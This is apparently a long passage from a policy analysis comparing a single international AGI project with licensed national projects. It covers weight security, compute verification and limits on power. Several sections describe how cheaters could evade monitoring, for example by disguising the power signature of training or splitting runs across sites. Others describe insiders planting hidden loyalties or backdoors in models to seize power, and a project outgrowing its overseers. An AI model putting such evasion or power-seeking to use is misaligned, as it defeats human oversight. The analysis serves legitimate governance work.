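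Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which is highly competent and would have more reason to steal from a western monopoly. They expect the US government to be able to secure several projects by protecting them or requiring companies to buy protection, though they say they are not experts on this. China would have less reason to steal if it joined an exclusive mandate, but the project would then employ people from states that spy on each other, and some members might want a private copy of the weights. Splitting the decryption key among the founders would mainly restrain the host country, but it would also help prevent such theft.

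A rival can also gain much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the three American agencies, six Chinese firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Four competing developers had sold access to these models. A single project could refuse to sell access to its best model, as MAGIC would. MacAskill's project would sell access and would have to monitor its customers.

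### How well the developers protect themselves now

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached RAND's SL3. The most detailed recent account is The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in which five people familiar with the matter describe internal warnings that began before ChatGPT launched in 2022. They say that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that some employees thought foreign governments could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. Some employees left meetings with leadership believing that the company's leaders cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

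In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". In August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed sources about a single company, and the engineer has only been charged, but it is still relevant to the choice between designs. If companies neglect security because they want to move fast, a mandate or a common licence rule would remove that excuse. But an engineer with a microphone is an insider, and a merger would not keep insiders out. It would also give a disloyal employee more to steal unless the project strictly limited what each person could see.

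### What a single project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse describes seven features that an American government AGI project would need to be safe, without taking a position on whether governments should centralize AGI development. Most of these features would also suit an international project, and several replace the outside pressure that a monopoly loses.

Technical teams would report to the leadership every quarter, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a fixed factor. According to the paper, OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at a factor of 4 and Google DeepMind at 6. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach these thresholds after roughly 5, 10 and 13 months, so the quarterly report would usually come first. For emergencies, the paper cites CRITIC, the American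 system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The staff member would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up, eventually from a board. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but a false alarm would delay the project only briefly.

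**Permission to continue.** The board, which would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, would need legal power to block the project, not just advise it. The technical team would have to present a safety case before and after pretraining, before the project used a model internally, and before it gave the model new access. The board could approve each safety case only by a supermajority. In an international project, the treaty would have to give the board this power. In her plan, the American president can stop any run alone, so the drafter would also have to decide who would hold that power instead.

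Within a single project, an audit team would look for gaps in the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A dissent procedure modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would send technical objections to a panel outside the objector's chain of command. The objector could stay anonymous by sending a representative. These checks are the nearest substitute for a rival's criticism, but everyone involved would still work for the same project.

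These features depend heavily on someone noticing that something is wrong. In 2026 nobody noticed for months, because a contractor was at fault and the records were hard to read. An auditor with the right to inspect suppliers would probably have helped more than a button that any engineer could press.

Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage in centralization, which is that a single project can adopt one set of danger thresholds at which it must stop, while licensed projects would depend on the common stop. But she concludes that developers can't yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that authorizes a single project in order to reach AGI quickly may not accept a pause.

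She would also have a separate division plan for the theft of weights, including how to negotiate with whoever has them, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Under a licensing regime, the authorizing body would need such a plan too, along with a rule requiring projects to report thefts to it immediately, even though the thief may be another licence holder.

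## Checking that everyone keeps the agreement

A project that loses control of its model weights or trains a larger model than its licence allows has good reason not to report it, so other states need their own ways to find out. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each party can tell if the others are complying.

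### What inspectors have to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates declared from undeclared use of compute. Declared use is what an operator reports, and inspectors have to confirm that the reported models, data and code are the real ones and meet the rules. Undeclared use can happen in a known data centre, if the operator leaves a training run out of its report, or in one that nobody has found.

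If only one project is authorized, the inspectors' main difficulty is confirming that no frontier training happens anywhere else. The member states also have to check the project itself, but that is easier because they run it jointly and their own people can work there.

A licensing regime needs the same proof, because a secret fourth project would break the agreement just as a secret second one would under a single-project agreement. It also needs evidence that each licensee's training run was as large as reported, that the evaluators tested the model it produced, and that nobody used that model to build a successor before the evaluators approved it. In the invented case, inspectors would have to collect this evidence from an American, a Chinese and a joint project, each of which employs people who would be reluctant to share it.

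Licensing national projects also makes cheating easier to hide. When only one international project may train frontier models, any frontier training run that inspectors find in a commercial data centre is a violation. Under licensing, inspectors who find a run at a licensee's site still have to establish whether it is the run the licensee declared and whether it has stayed within its cap.

### Is a monopoly easier to check?

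Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that an international monopoly needs less invasive monitoring than a verification regime. Under a verification regime, as under licensing, states and firms keep developing AI within limits that someone checks. Monitors have to supervise training runs closely enough to tell a permitted system from a forbidden one. Under a monopoly, any such run outside the project is forbidden, so monitors don't have to make that distinction. The finer the distinctions in a treaty, the more likely its monitors are to miss a violation until it is too late.

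The argument goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, a failed American plan for the international control of atomic energy. The report found "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. It predicted endless disputes about which uses of nuclear science were acceptable, and proposed that an international body take control of the whole field, including the uranium mines.

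Emery-Xu and his co-authors also compare both designs with non-proliferation, in which a few leading powers keep the technology, stop it from spreading and agree on norms for its use. Non-proliferation is easier to monitor than either design because tracking goods that cross a border is less invasive than tracking what a state does at home. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. But the leading powers can still race each other. In the invented case, non-proliferation would amount to licensing the American and Chinese projects without conditions, which would not help if the main danger came from what those projects were building.

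Verified limits have the weakest historical support. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers that gave up biological weapons had nuclear ones, and the Biological Weapons Convention contained no provisions for verification. The United States left the treaty on missile defence once such defences began to look workable. However, the same article also lists the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which provide for inspections. Major powers have therefore let foreign inspectors in before, and giving up a technology that has no substitute seems to be harder for them.

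Emery-Xu and colleagues rate non-proliferation as the most feasible option, but conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly will work best. The answer depends on verification technology that was unproven in 2024 and on how much scrutiny great powers will tolerate.

One problem with their claim about monopoly is that most data centres would remain. Companies would still need large clusters of chips around the world to serve existing models to customers, and many of those clusters could also train a new model. A secret training run drawing 200 megawatts (MW) would use only a fifth of the power at a 1,000 MW campus. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a monopoly might have to track chips. But their argument applies fully only if the authorized project controls every large cluster in the world, as the 1946 plan would have controlled every mine.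 Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI would give the project that much control.

How much easier a monopoly is to check depends on how strictly training is restricted outside it. If ordinary data centres may not train models at all, inspectors only have to find out whether they are training. If they may train models using less than $10^{27}$ FLOP, as under MacAskill's plan, inspectors also need to know how large each run is and whether several small runs are parts of a big one. That would take much of the access that a licensing regime requires.

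A mandate does give the inspectors more time. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise comparing how long a violation takes to discover with how long the violator needs to break out. By the lead formula used earlier, the secret 5-unit project would be about a year further behind a pooled project than behind licensees with equal caps. The search is equally hard in both cases, but under the mandate the inspectors would have about a year longer to complete it, provided that the authorized project has not used up its lead by pausing.

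### How large a forbidden run is

What inspectors can find depends on the size of the run. Suppose a state wants to do $10^{27}$ FLOP in secret within 180 days, and that its chips deliver 40% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a unit. The state needs

$$\frac{10^{27}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 180 \times 86{,}400} \approx 160{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

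Scher and Thiergart of MIRI's governance team estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The secret run would therefore need about 210 MW. Spreading the run over a full year would halve the chips and power the state needs, but inspectors would have twice as long to notice.

A lower threshold makes the smallest forbidden run much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a limit. These limits range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. The next table shows the smallest run that would break each limit in 180 days with the same chips, and how the paper describes the outside appearance of a site running it.

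| Limit (FLOP) | Chips | Power | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ | 160,000 | 210 MW | A very large campus |
| $10^{26}$ | 16,000 | 21 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| $10^{25}$ | 1,600 | 2 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| $10^{24}$ | 160 | 0.2 MW | Not much more than a shipping container |

MAGIC's threshold is $10^{24}$, so its inspectors would be looking for something of the size given in the last row of the table. Below a few times $10^{25}$, nobody could be confident that the rest of the world was complying. A cautious drafter who wants a lower threshold could use it to regulate known sites and promise members certainty only about much larger runs.

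The table also goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the performance chips deliver per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. Assuming better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, the power needed falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. The 210 MW run would then need less than 10 MW after a little over two and a half years. If the treaty kept all new chips away from cheaters, so that only the algorithms improved, this would take more than four years.

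One response is to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, sorted by whether they target covert projects, declared high-risk organizations, declared chips or the general spread of knowledge. But ideas are easier to hide than chips, and monitors would have to watch people as well as buildings. An exclusive mandate helps somewhat because training methods are less likely to leak from one project than from three licensees.

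Splitting a run among many sites also weakens the signal. The 210 MW run would draw about 8 MW per building if it were divided among 25 buildings. But the buildings would have to exchange data constantly, and the state would need more staff, suppliers and cover stories. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that training methods needing less communication between sites will make any given threshold harder to enforce.

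### Which methods are ready

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop. Two of the eight proposals they compared include no method for this search.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2025–2026 |
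|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Feasible while there are few suppliers, but many existing chips are unaccounted for |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now above about 10 MW |
| Power meters at the site | Whether training is under way | Works on simulated data |
| On-site inspection | The state of chips and monitoring equipment | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
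| Rerunning declared work | Whether a project's reports are true | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Devices that report what chips compute | Which programs and models ran | Needs research; present versions can probably be tricked |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now, with uncertain results |

**Chip registers.** Inspectors could follow each advanced AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because only a few firms can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that in the worst case states could stop production altogether.

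The chips that already exist are the problem, because some have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, which would still leave on the order of a million chips with no known owner. If these matched the chips in the calculation above, they would be enough for six forbidden runs. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. Once a register covers every new chip, though, the old ones need to be searched for only once, and the hidden chips become more outdated each year.

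**Satellites and power records.** Satellites can photograph a country's data centres without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a program that sorted satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The 10 MW limit comes from that one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records distinguish data centres less clearly, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation.

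These figures assume that nobody is deliberately hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, although they consider the upper end difficult. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 180 days would need more than 100,000 H100s, which is one of the better arguments for a threshold at that level. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be feasible under water only in demanding conditions. Monitors would be most likely to notice such a site while it was being built.

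Inspectors can put a power meter on the incoming supply of a known data centre. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation.

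The program still caught 87% of runs within a day when the rhythm was hidden by the most successful disguise tested. In a small experiment, that disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%. Nobody has tested this on a full-sized run, but if the increase were the same, the operator would need about 310,000 chips instead of 160,000, and about 400 MW instead of 210 MW.

Metering fits an exclusive mandate best. It can show inspectors, without their entering the building, that an ordinary data centre is probably training something. It does not identify the model or reliably measure the size of the run. If the rules outside the project allow fine-tuning or small training runs, the meter will detect those as well, and inspectors will have to ask for more information.

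*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable". Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and visit at short notice, but they can't watch every site all the time. The same study cites a scale of audit quality whose highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's proposers judged that its highest levels are not yet feasible.

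**Declared training runs.** In a licensing regime, inspectors need to test each project's account of its work. The project would record its training in pieces, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat a random selection and compare the results. If a project had falsified 1% of the pieces, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. The inspectors would also add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, because a project can report accurately on nine-tenths of its chips and leave out the rest. Baker and his co-authors say that the trusted computers and the tests for forged records still need work.

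**Reporting devices.** A more direct check would be for the chips to log their own activity, or for a device beside them to intercept the data they exchange. Baker and colleagues think that chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and that separate devices would suit chips already installed. Some of the necessary security features are already common. Still, a state has to trust the manufacturer, which may be in a rival's territory. Until the technology improves substantially, cheats will probably find ways around both kinds of device.

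A data centre that draws 210 MW needs builders, electricians, engineers and managers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect that states could use human sources within a year. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but that their value depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A state that punishes informers could probably keep a small site secret for a long time.

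Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of verification rather than a single method. Three are technical and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). Each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but only those that rely on people are ready to use now. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to start with satellites, inspectors and informants, and make the technical checks a later obligation. This is a bigger problem for licensed national projects than for a single authorized project, because most of the missing tools are for checking what happens inside a declared project.

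### False alarms

Every method will sometimes accuse the innocent. Suppose that inspectors monitor 200 sites, and that at each site there is a 1% chance per year of an alarm although nothing is wrong. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

If 200 sites each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per year, there would be two false alarms a year on average. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are about 500 data centres above 10 MW, and with that many sites the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be more than 99%. To keep that chance to 5% with 200 sites, each site could have a false alarm only about once in 3,900 years.

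A yearly false-alarm rate of 1% per site is already ambitious. Kimpson and colleagues combined the five-minute observations into a day-long test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If inspectors ran this test daily at 200 sites, they would get about 73 false alarms a year. Testing less often would reduce that number, but a new run would go unnoticed for longer.

Some data centres that comply with the agreement would repeatedly set off the alarm. A company that runs a large batch of questions through a finished model, for instance to test it, may produce a cycle similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list for each facility of the signals its equipment produces, but an operator who knows the list could make a forbidden run look like one of those signals.

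Suppose also that a real violation happens at one of the 200 sites every ten years, and that the monitors catch 90% of violations. They would get 0.09 true alarms and two false ones a year, so about one alarm in 23 would be real. A government that sabotaged a data centre after a single alarm would almost certainly be attacking a company that had followed the rules.

If a second check is independent of the first, clears 99% of the innocent sites and confirms 90% of the guilty ones, false accusations drop to one in 50 years, and about four out of five confirmed alarms are real. Independence is the weak point, because a strange but lawful program could set off two instruments that both measure electricity. Following a power alarm with an inspection is therefore better than relying on two power alarms.

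The treaty should therefore specify what happens between an alarm and a penalty. The operator might have 24 hours to explain, and inspectors might be allowed to enter within three days. If the state refuses them entry, the other members could treat the refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues note for nuclear safeguards. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A few days of checking would matter little in a 180-day run.

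A world that relies on threats of sabotage may have no such procedure. Barnett and Scher worry that this situation is stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's projects, and it is hard to predict how much they will see. If only one project is authorized, an alarm outside it is easier to interpret, because no legitimate frontier run could have caused it. If several projects are licensed, an alarm at a licensed site may come from a paperwork error, but rivals who already distrust the project could take it as proof of cheating.

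### Secrets that inspectors might see

An inspector who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn what its owner most wants to hide. This could be a company's model weights, training methods or customer data, or a defence ministry's list of targets or the software flaws it plans to exploit in a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast explosives, which inspectors can count without making them less useful, with cyber weapons, which work only as long as the other side doesn't know about them.

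The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that shows a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. It notes that a scheme that would be reasonable for road traffic figures could be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Information about frontier projects is much closer in sensitivity to the Coca-Cola formula than to traffic figures.

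The simplest way for inspectors to check compliance is to take measurements from outside a data center. A power meter, for example, gives them a single series of numbers that can't reveal a model's weights. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would exempt universities and most companies.

For checks that need more detail, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" on the line between a cluster and the outside world. The device would record fingerprints of the traffic, which are short codes computed from the data, from which nobody can work out the data itself. The owner could keep the traffic private, but in a dispute would have to produce traffic that matches the fingerprints. Such a device might also help to expose a run spread over several declared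 sites, since the sites would have to send each other large amounts of data. So far it exists only as a schematic design.

Inspectors could also run an agreed test on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The project would load its records there, and only the test result would leave the cluster. This would let a licensing body check a training run without holding the weights. The difficulty is building a machine that two enemies trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that each side has to understand the technology completely to be sure it does what the other side promises, and the same knowledge makes tampering easier.

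Inspections have to start no later than the licence rules that tighten the projects' security. Barnett and Scher note that a regime based on sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival states can't see their progress. Today, spies can give each government some idea of how far the other has got. If a licence forces the American and Chinese projects to meet RAND's SL5, the level that would stop a hostile state, the spies will see much less. Without inspections, each government will then have to guess at the other's progress, with a motive to assume the worst.

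Under either design, members probably can't verify military AI systems outside large data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political challenges. Drafters would do better to leave drones out of the agreement and insist that military data centres accept the same outside power meters as commercial ones. If a government refuses, the other members can't know whether its military data centres contain the secret project they fear.

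Emery-Xu and colleagues' best argument for a monopoly is that licensing would threaten secrecy by requiring inspectors to enter the most sensitive laboratories of rival states. But a monopoly would also expose secrets, because American and Chinese researchers would have to pool their training methods to build one model. A government that will not show its methods to a visiting inspector would have to share them routinely with its rival's scientists.

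## Limiting the power of the authorized projects

The scientists in a joint project would know how to build the most capable system in the world, and an exclusive mandate would forbid anyone else to try. Once the project succeeded, the authorizing states might therefore be unable to control it or revoke its mandate. Licensing several projects avoids this problem only if they stay close in strength and each remains under some domestic control.

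### How a monopoly gains power

Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways merging the western projects would concentrate power. A monopoly would not have to sell its best systems quickly to keep its customers, so it could reserve them for its own use, and everyone else would fall further behind. Income from a product that nobody else may sell would also let it buy more chips and, unless the rules forbid it, pay for advertising, media companies and lobbyists.

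A monopoly also makes a hidden loyalty harder to find. Someone on the staff could train a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everybody, and most of the people with the skill to detect this would work for the project.

The project would also grow closer to its government. The fewer projects there are, the more attention each gets from officials, since a president's time is limited. The project would gain access to state resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. This should be less of a problem for an international project, but under MacAskill's plan, Intelsat for AGI, the United States would host half the computing power and hold a majority of the votes.

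In the worst case, a small group seizes the state. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, and some of them may refuse or talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to a system that nobody outside has seen. Without oversight, they could use it to consolidate power with little help from anyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which refers readers to a study of such coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, adds that armies may come to depend on AI. Insiders could then take control of the army through a backdoor or instructions they had secretly added earlier. A cyberattack could disable an automated army or give the attacker control of its weapons.

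Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the obvious choice to decide whose instructions an AGI obeys is the project's governing board, which would have the last word wherever the AGI's written principles were unclear. The board would then also control whatever systems the AGI built. If superintelligence followed quickly, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could then choose whether to hand power back.

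Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long that pace lasts, and whether the project can keep going without outside suppliers. MacAskill writes in a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he has become more hesitant about such a project since he first drafted the plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted.

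Which outsiders could stop the leading project depends on who runs it. A government can watch a company and, if necessary, take it over. Other countries can threaten a national project with war or cut off its chip supplies. A consortium of governments has more military power than one state, may include the whole chip supply chain, and faces fewer potential enemies. If every capable state signed an exclusive mandate, the project would have the best protection against sabotage, but no outsider would be strong enough to oppose it, so only its internal rules could limit its power.

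### A coalition or a single government

MacAskill accepts this danger but thinks an American national project would be worse than his coalition. Each partner in a coalition fears that another will disempower it, so each will insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want that than one leader picked at random.

The effect can be large. Suppose that each of the nine founders' leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting absolute power, an invented and probably unkind figure. With one vote per country, the chance that at least five of the nine want it is

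$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{9-k}\approx 0.09\%,$$

or about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 10 for a single country. Real leaders' ambitions are not independent, because an authoritarian fashion can spread from one democracy to the next, but the median would still give some protection.

But MacAskill's plan doesn't give each country one vote. The United States would hold 52%, so the American leader would be the median voter on any question that needs a simple majority, and the risk would return to 1 in 10. The protection applies only to the short list of major decisions, which covers deploying a model and the principles it must follow, but not starting or stopping a training run. It is unclear whether "deploy" includes use inside the project, which is where the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* would begin.

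Forethought would weight the votes because, with one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It would fix the weights in advance because, with one vote per person, a country could gain control by increasing its population, and AGI may make it possible to create digital citizens very quickly. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations change.

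Forethought would also limit the coalition to democracies, partly because people in the countries most likely to join are less supportive of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation to all 8 billion adds only about one more. That may be right as a measure of the diversity of values represented, but it would not reassure someone in India or China, who would have no say under either a single ruler or a coalition of other countries.

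Hadshar and Davidson call a western merger "probably net bad" because they have found no plan for one with strong enough safeguards. They compare a monopoly with several regulated companies, not with a national project. MacAskill partly agrees, since he lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project relative to regulated private companies. They disagree mostly about what would happen without the coalition. The coalition would be an improvement on an American state monopoly, but it would probably concentrate power more than four regulated firms would.

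They also list ways they could be wrong. Someone might design a single project that reliably sells its services and resists a coup. Loss of control to AI might be the greater danger, although they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned systems below 10% and doubt that this risk outweighs the danger from concentrated power. They haven't modelled the trade-off. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them, and that the good versions of both depend on a competent American government.

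In the earlier accident example, where half of each project's 2% risk came from shared flaws, the chance of at least one disaster was 4% with three projects and 2% with one. If permanent dictatorship is as bad as such a disaster, a monopoly is worth having only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than two percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so a drafter who chooses a monopoly can't rely on the accident figures alone.

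### Who can outvote whom in Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan relies heavily on the two-thirds majority for major decisions. The United States has 52% of the equity and the other eight founders together have 15%, for a total of 67%, just above the 66.7% they need. If the remaining equity counts toward the total but nobody votes it in favour, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point can block a major decision.

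This changes if some of the equity is left out of the total when votes are allocated. Companies may buy into the 23% that is for sale, but they get no votes. The draft treaty allocates votes "in proportion to equity" and does not specify whether non-voting shares count toward the total. The same question applies to unsold shares on the first day, before anyone has bought the 23%.

| What counts as a vote | Total votes | US share | Votes the US needs from others for two-thirds |
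|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except half of the equity for sale, which companies buy | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| All except the 23% for sale, which companies buy | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States can pass major decisions alone if at least 22 of the 100 points carry no votes. The scenario in the last row is possible because it is also unclear whether the 10% for states in good standing carries votes. MacAskill's rationale for the voting rules implies that any country's equity carries a vote, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many of these states would not be members. The plan also gives seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Apart from India and China, no state would get close to 1% from this pool, and its recipients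 may not have invested anything.

The rule that six of the nine founders must also agree to a major decision would restrain the United States even if it held every vote, but the draft treaty omits it. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so without the rule the United States could, with 67.5% of the votes, change the treaty on its own, including the clause that puts half of the computing power in other countries. A drafter who restores the rule should also protect it from amendment.

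Even the rule for founders gives less protection than it seems to. The United States and its four intelligence partners are five of the founders, so they need the support of only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four can block a decision only if they all refuse, and any one of them could be persuaded to give way. The countries other than the United States have at most 48% of the votes, so they can refuse to let the project release a model but can't order it to do anything, such as pause.

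Forethought's history of Intelsat describes a better formula. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, it needed only 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the European members alone could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

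This formula's advantage is that it counts other governments' support separately, so a larger American share cannot replace it. An AGI treaty could require the American vote plus half of the other governments' votes. That fraction would stay the same whoever buys the remaining equity.

Intelsat is also the best evidence that a dominant member will later accept less power. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and, after a transition that lasted until 1979, took management of the system away from Comsat, the American company that had run it. When the United States signed the interim text, it already expected to lose its dominant position. But it needed its partners, because a satellite is useless without ground stations, and foreign governments had to build those or let Americans build them. MacAskill's interim arrangement could last for five years after AGI, and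 by then the United States might need much less from Japan or Germany. The promise to renegotiate should therefore take effect earlier, for example when a model first proves able to do AI research on its own.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a convention with such a trigger. When AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. Forethought doubts whether enforcement would work. The trigger would work better inside an existing mandate, because member states could agree in advance that permission to train lapses at the threshold unless they renew it.

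### Checks on a project stronger than its overseers

Voting rules restrain a project only as long as its staff and its host government obey them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it has huge amounts of power. Some of the proposed checks depend much more on the project's obedience than others do.

**Split weights.** To split the decryption key among the nine founders, MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The key, a number $k$, becomes the starting value of a random curve,

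$$f(x) = k + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5,$$

calculated in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine it completely, while five leave every possible value of $k$ equally likely. No amount of intelligence gets around this, so a superintelligent system would have to steal a sixth point instead of calculating it.

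Splitting a model protects it only until the founders unlock it, and a system that works around the clock is never locked again. The host could then copy it or use it to train an unsplit successor. The founders' consent should therefore expire every few weeks, and the project should have to split each new model before using it. Both rules work only while the founders can see what the project is training.

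**Kill switches.** MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept a switch that other founders can use on American data centres. He therefore mentions Lukas Finnveden's suggestion that each founder own a fixed share of the chips, which it may destroy if it thinks others have broken the agreement. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the United States would own 78% of the chips. By the lead formula used earlier, the project would then be set back by less than two months if the other eight founders destroyed all of theirs. If those eight instead owned the half of the chips outside the United States, the setback would be about five months.

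Even that would matter only during development. After the project has built an AGI, destroying half of its chips would halve the number of copies it can run, but the United States would still have the system on its half of the chips and its partners would have nothing. The threat is strongest before the decisive training run, so founders would have to act on suspicion rather than wait for proof.

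A switch can also be designed to stop the chips unless the founders renew their permission every week. If the host expelled its partners, its own chips would stop too. This is probably the best kind of switch for overseers who expect to become the weaker side, because they don't have to reach the building. But it works only if a state that physically holds the chips can't alter them, and the project would have some of the world's best chip engineers and eventually an AI that might outperform them.

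**Limits on profit and lobbying.** Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies and lobby politicians. Auditors and courts could enforce these limits from the start, while the project still needs public money and permits. But the member states receive the profits. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would receive 52% of distributed profits, so it would lose the most from a cap on prices, and it would also have the majority needed to decide most questions.

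If ministers and their staff ask the project's models for advice every day, that advice would be the project's most direct influence on them, and limits on lobbying wouldn't cover it. The limits are still worth having in the early years, because they would make it harder for the project to build the political support it would need to remove the other checks.

**Outside access.** Competition would normally force a developer to share what it has. A monopoly would share only as a matter of policy, which Hadshar and Davidson note is easier to reverse than competition. They suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. For a world with several projects, they also suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows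 fivefold a year, a buyer of those weights would be at most about 17 months behind the leader.

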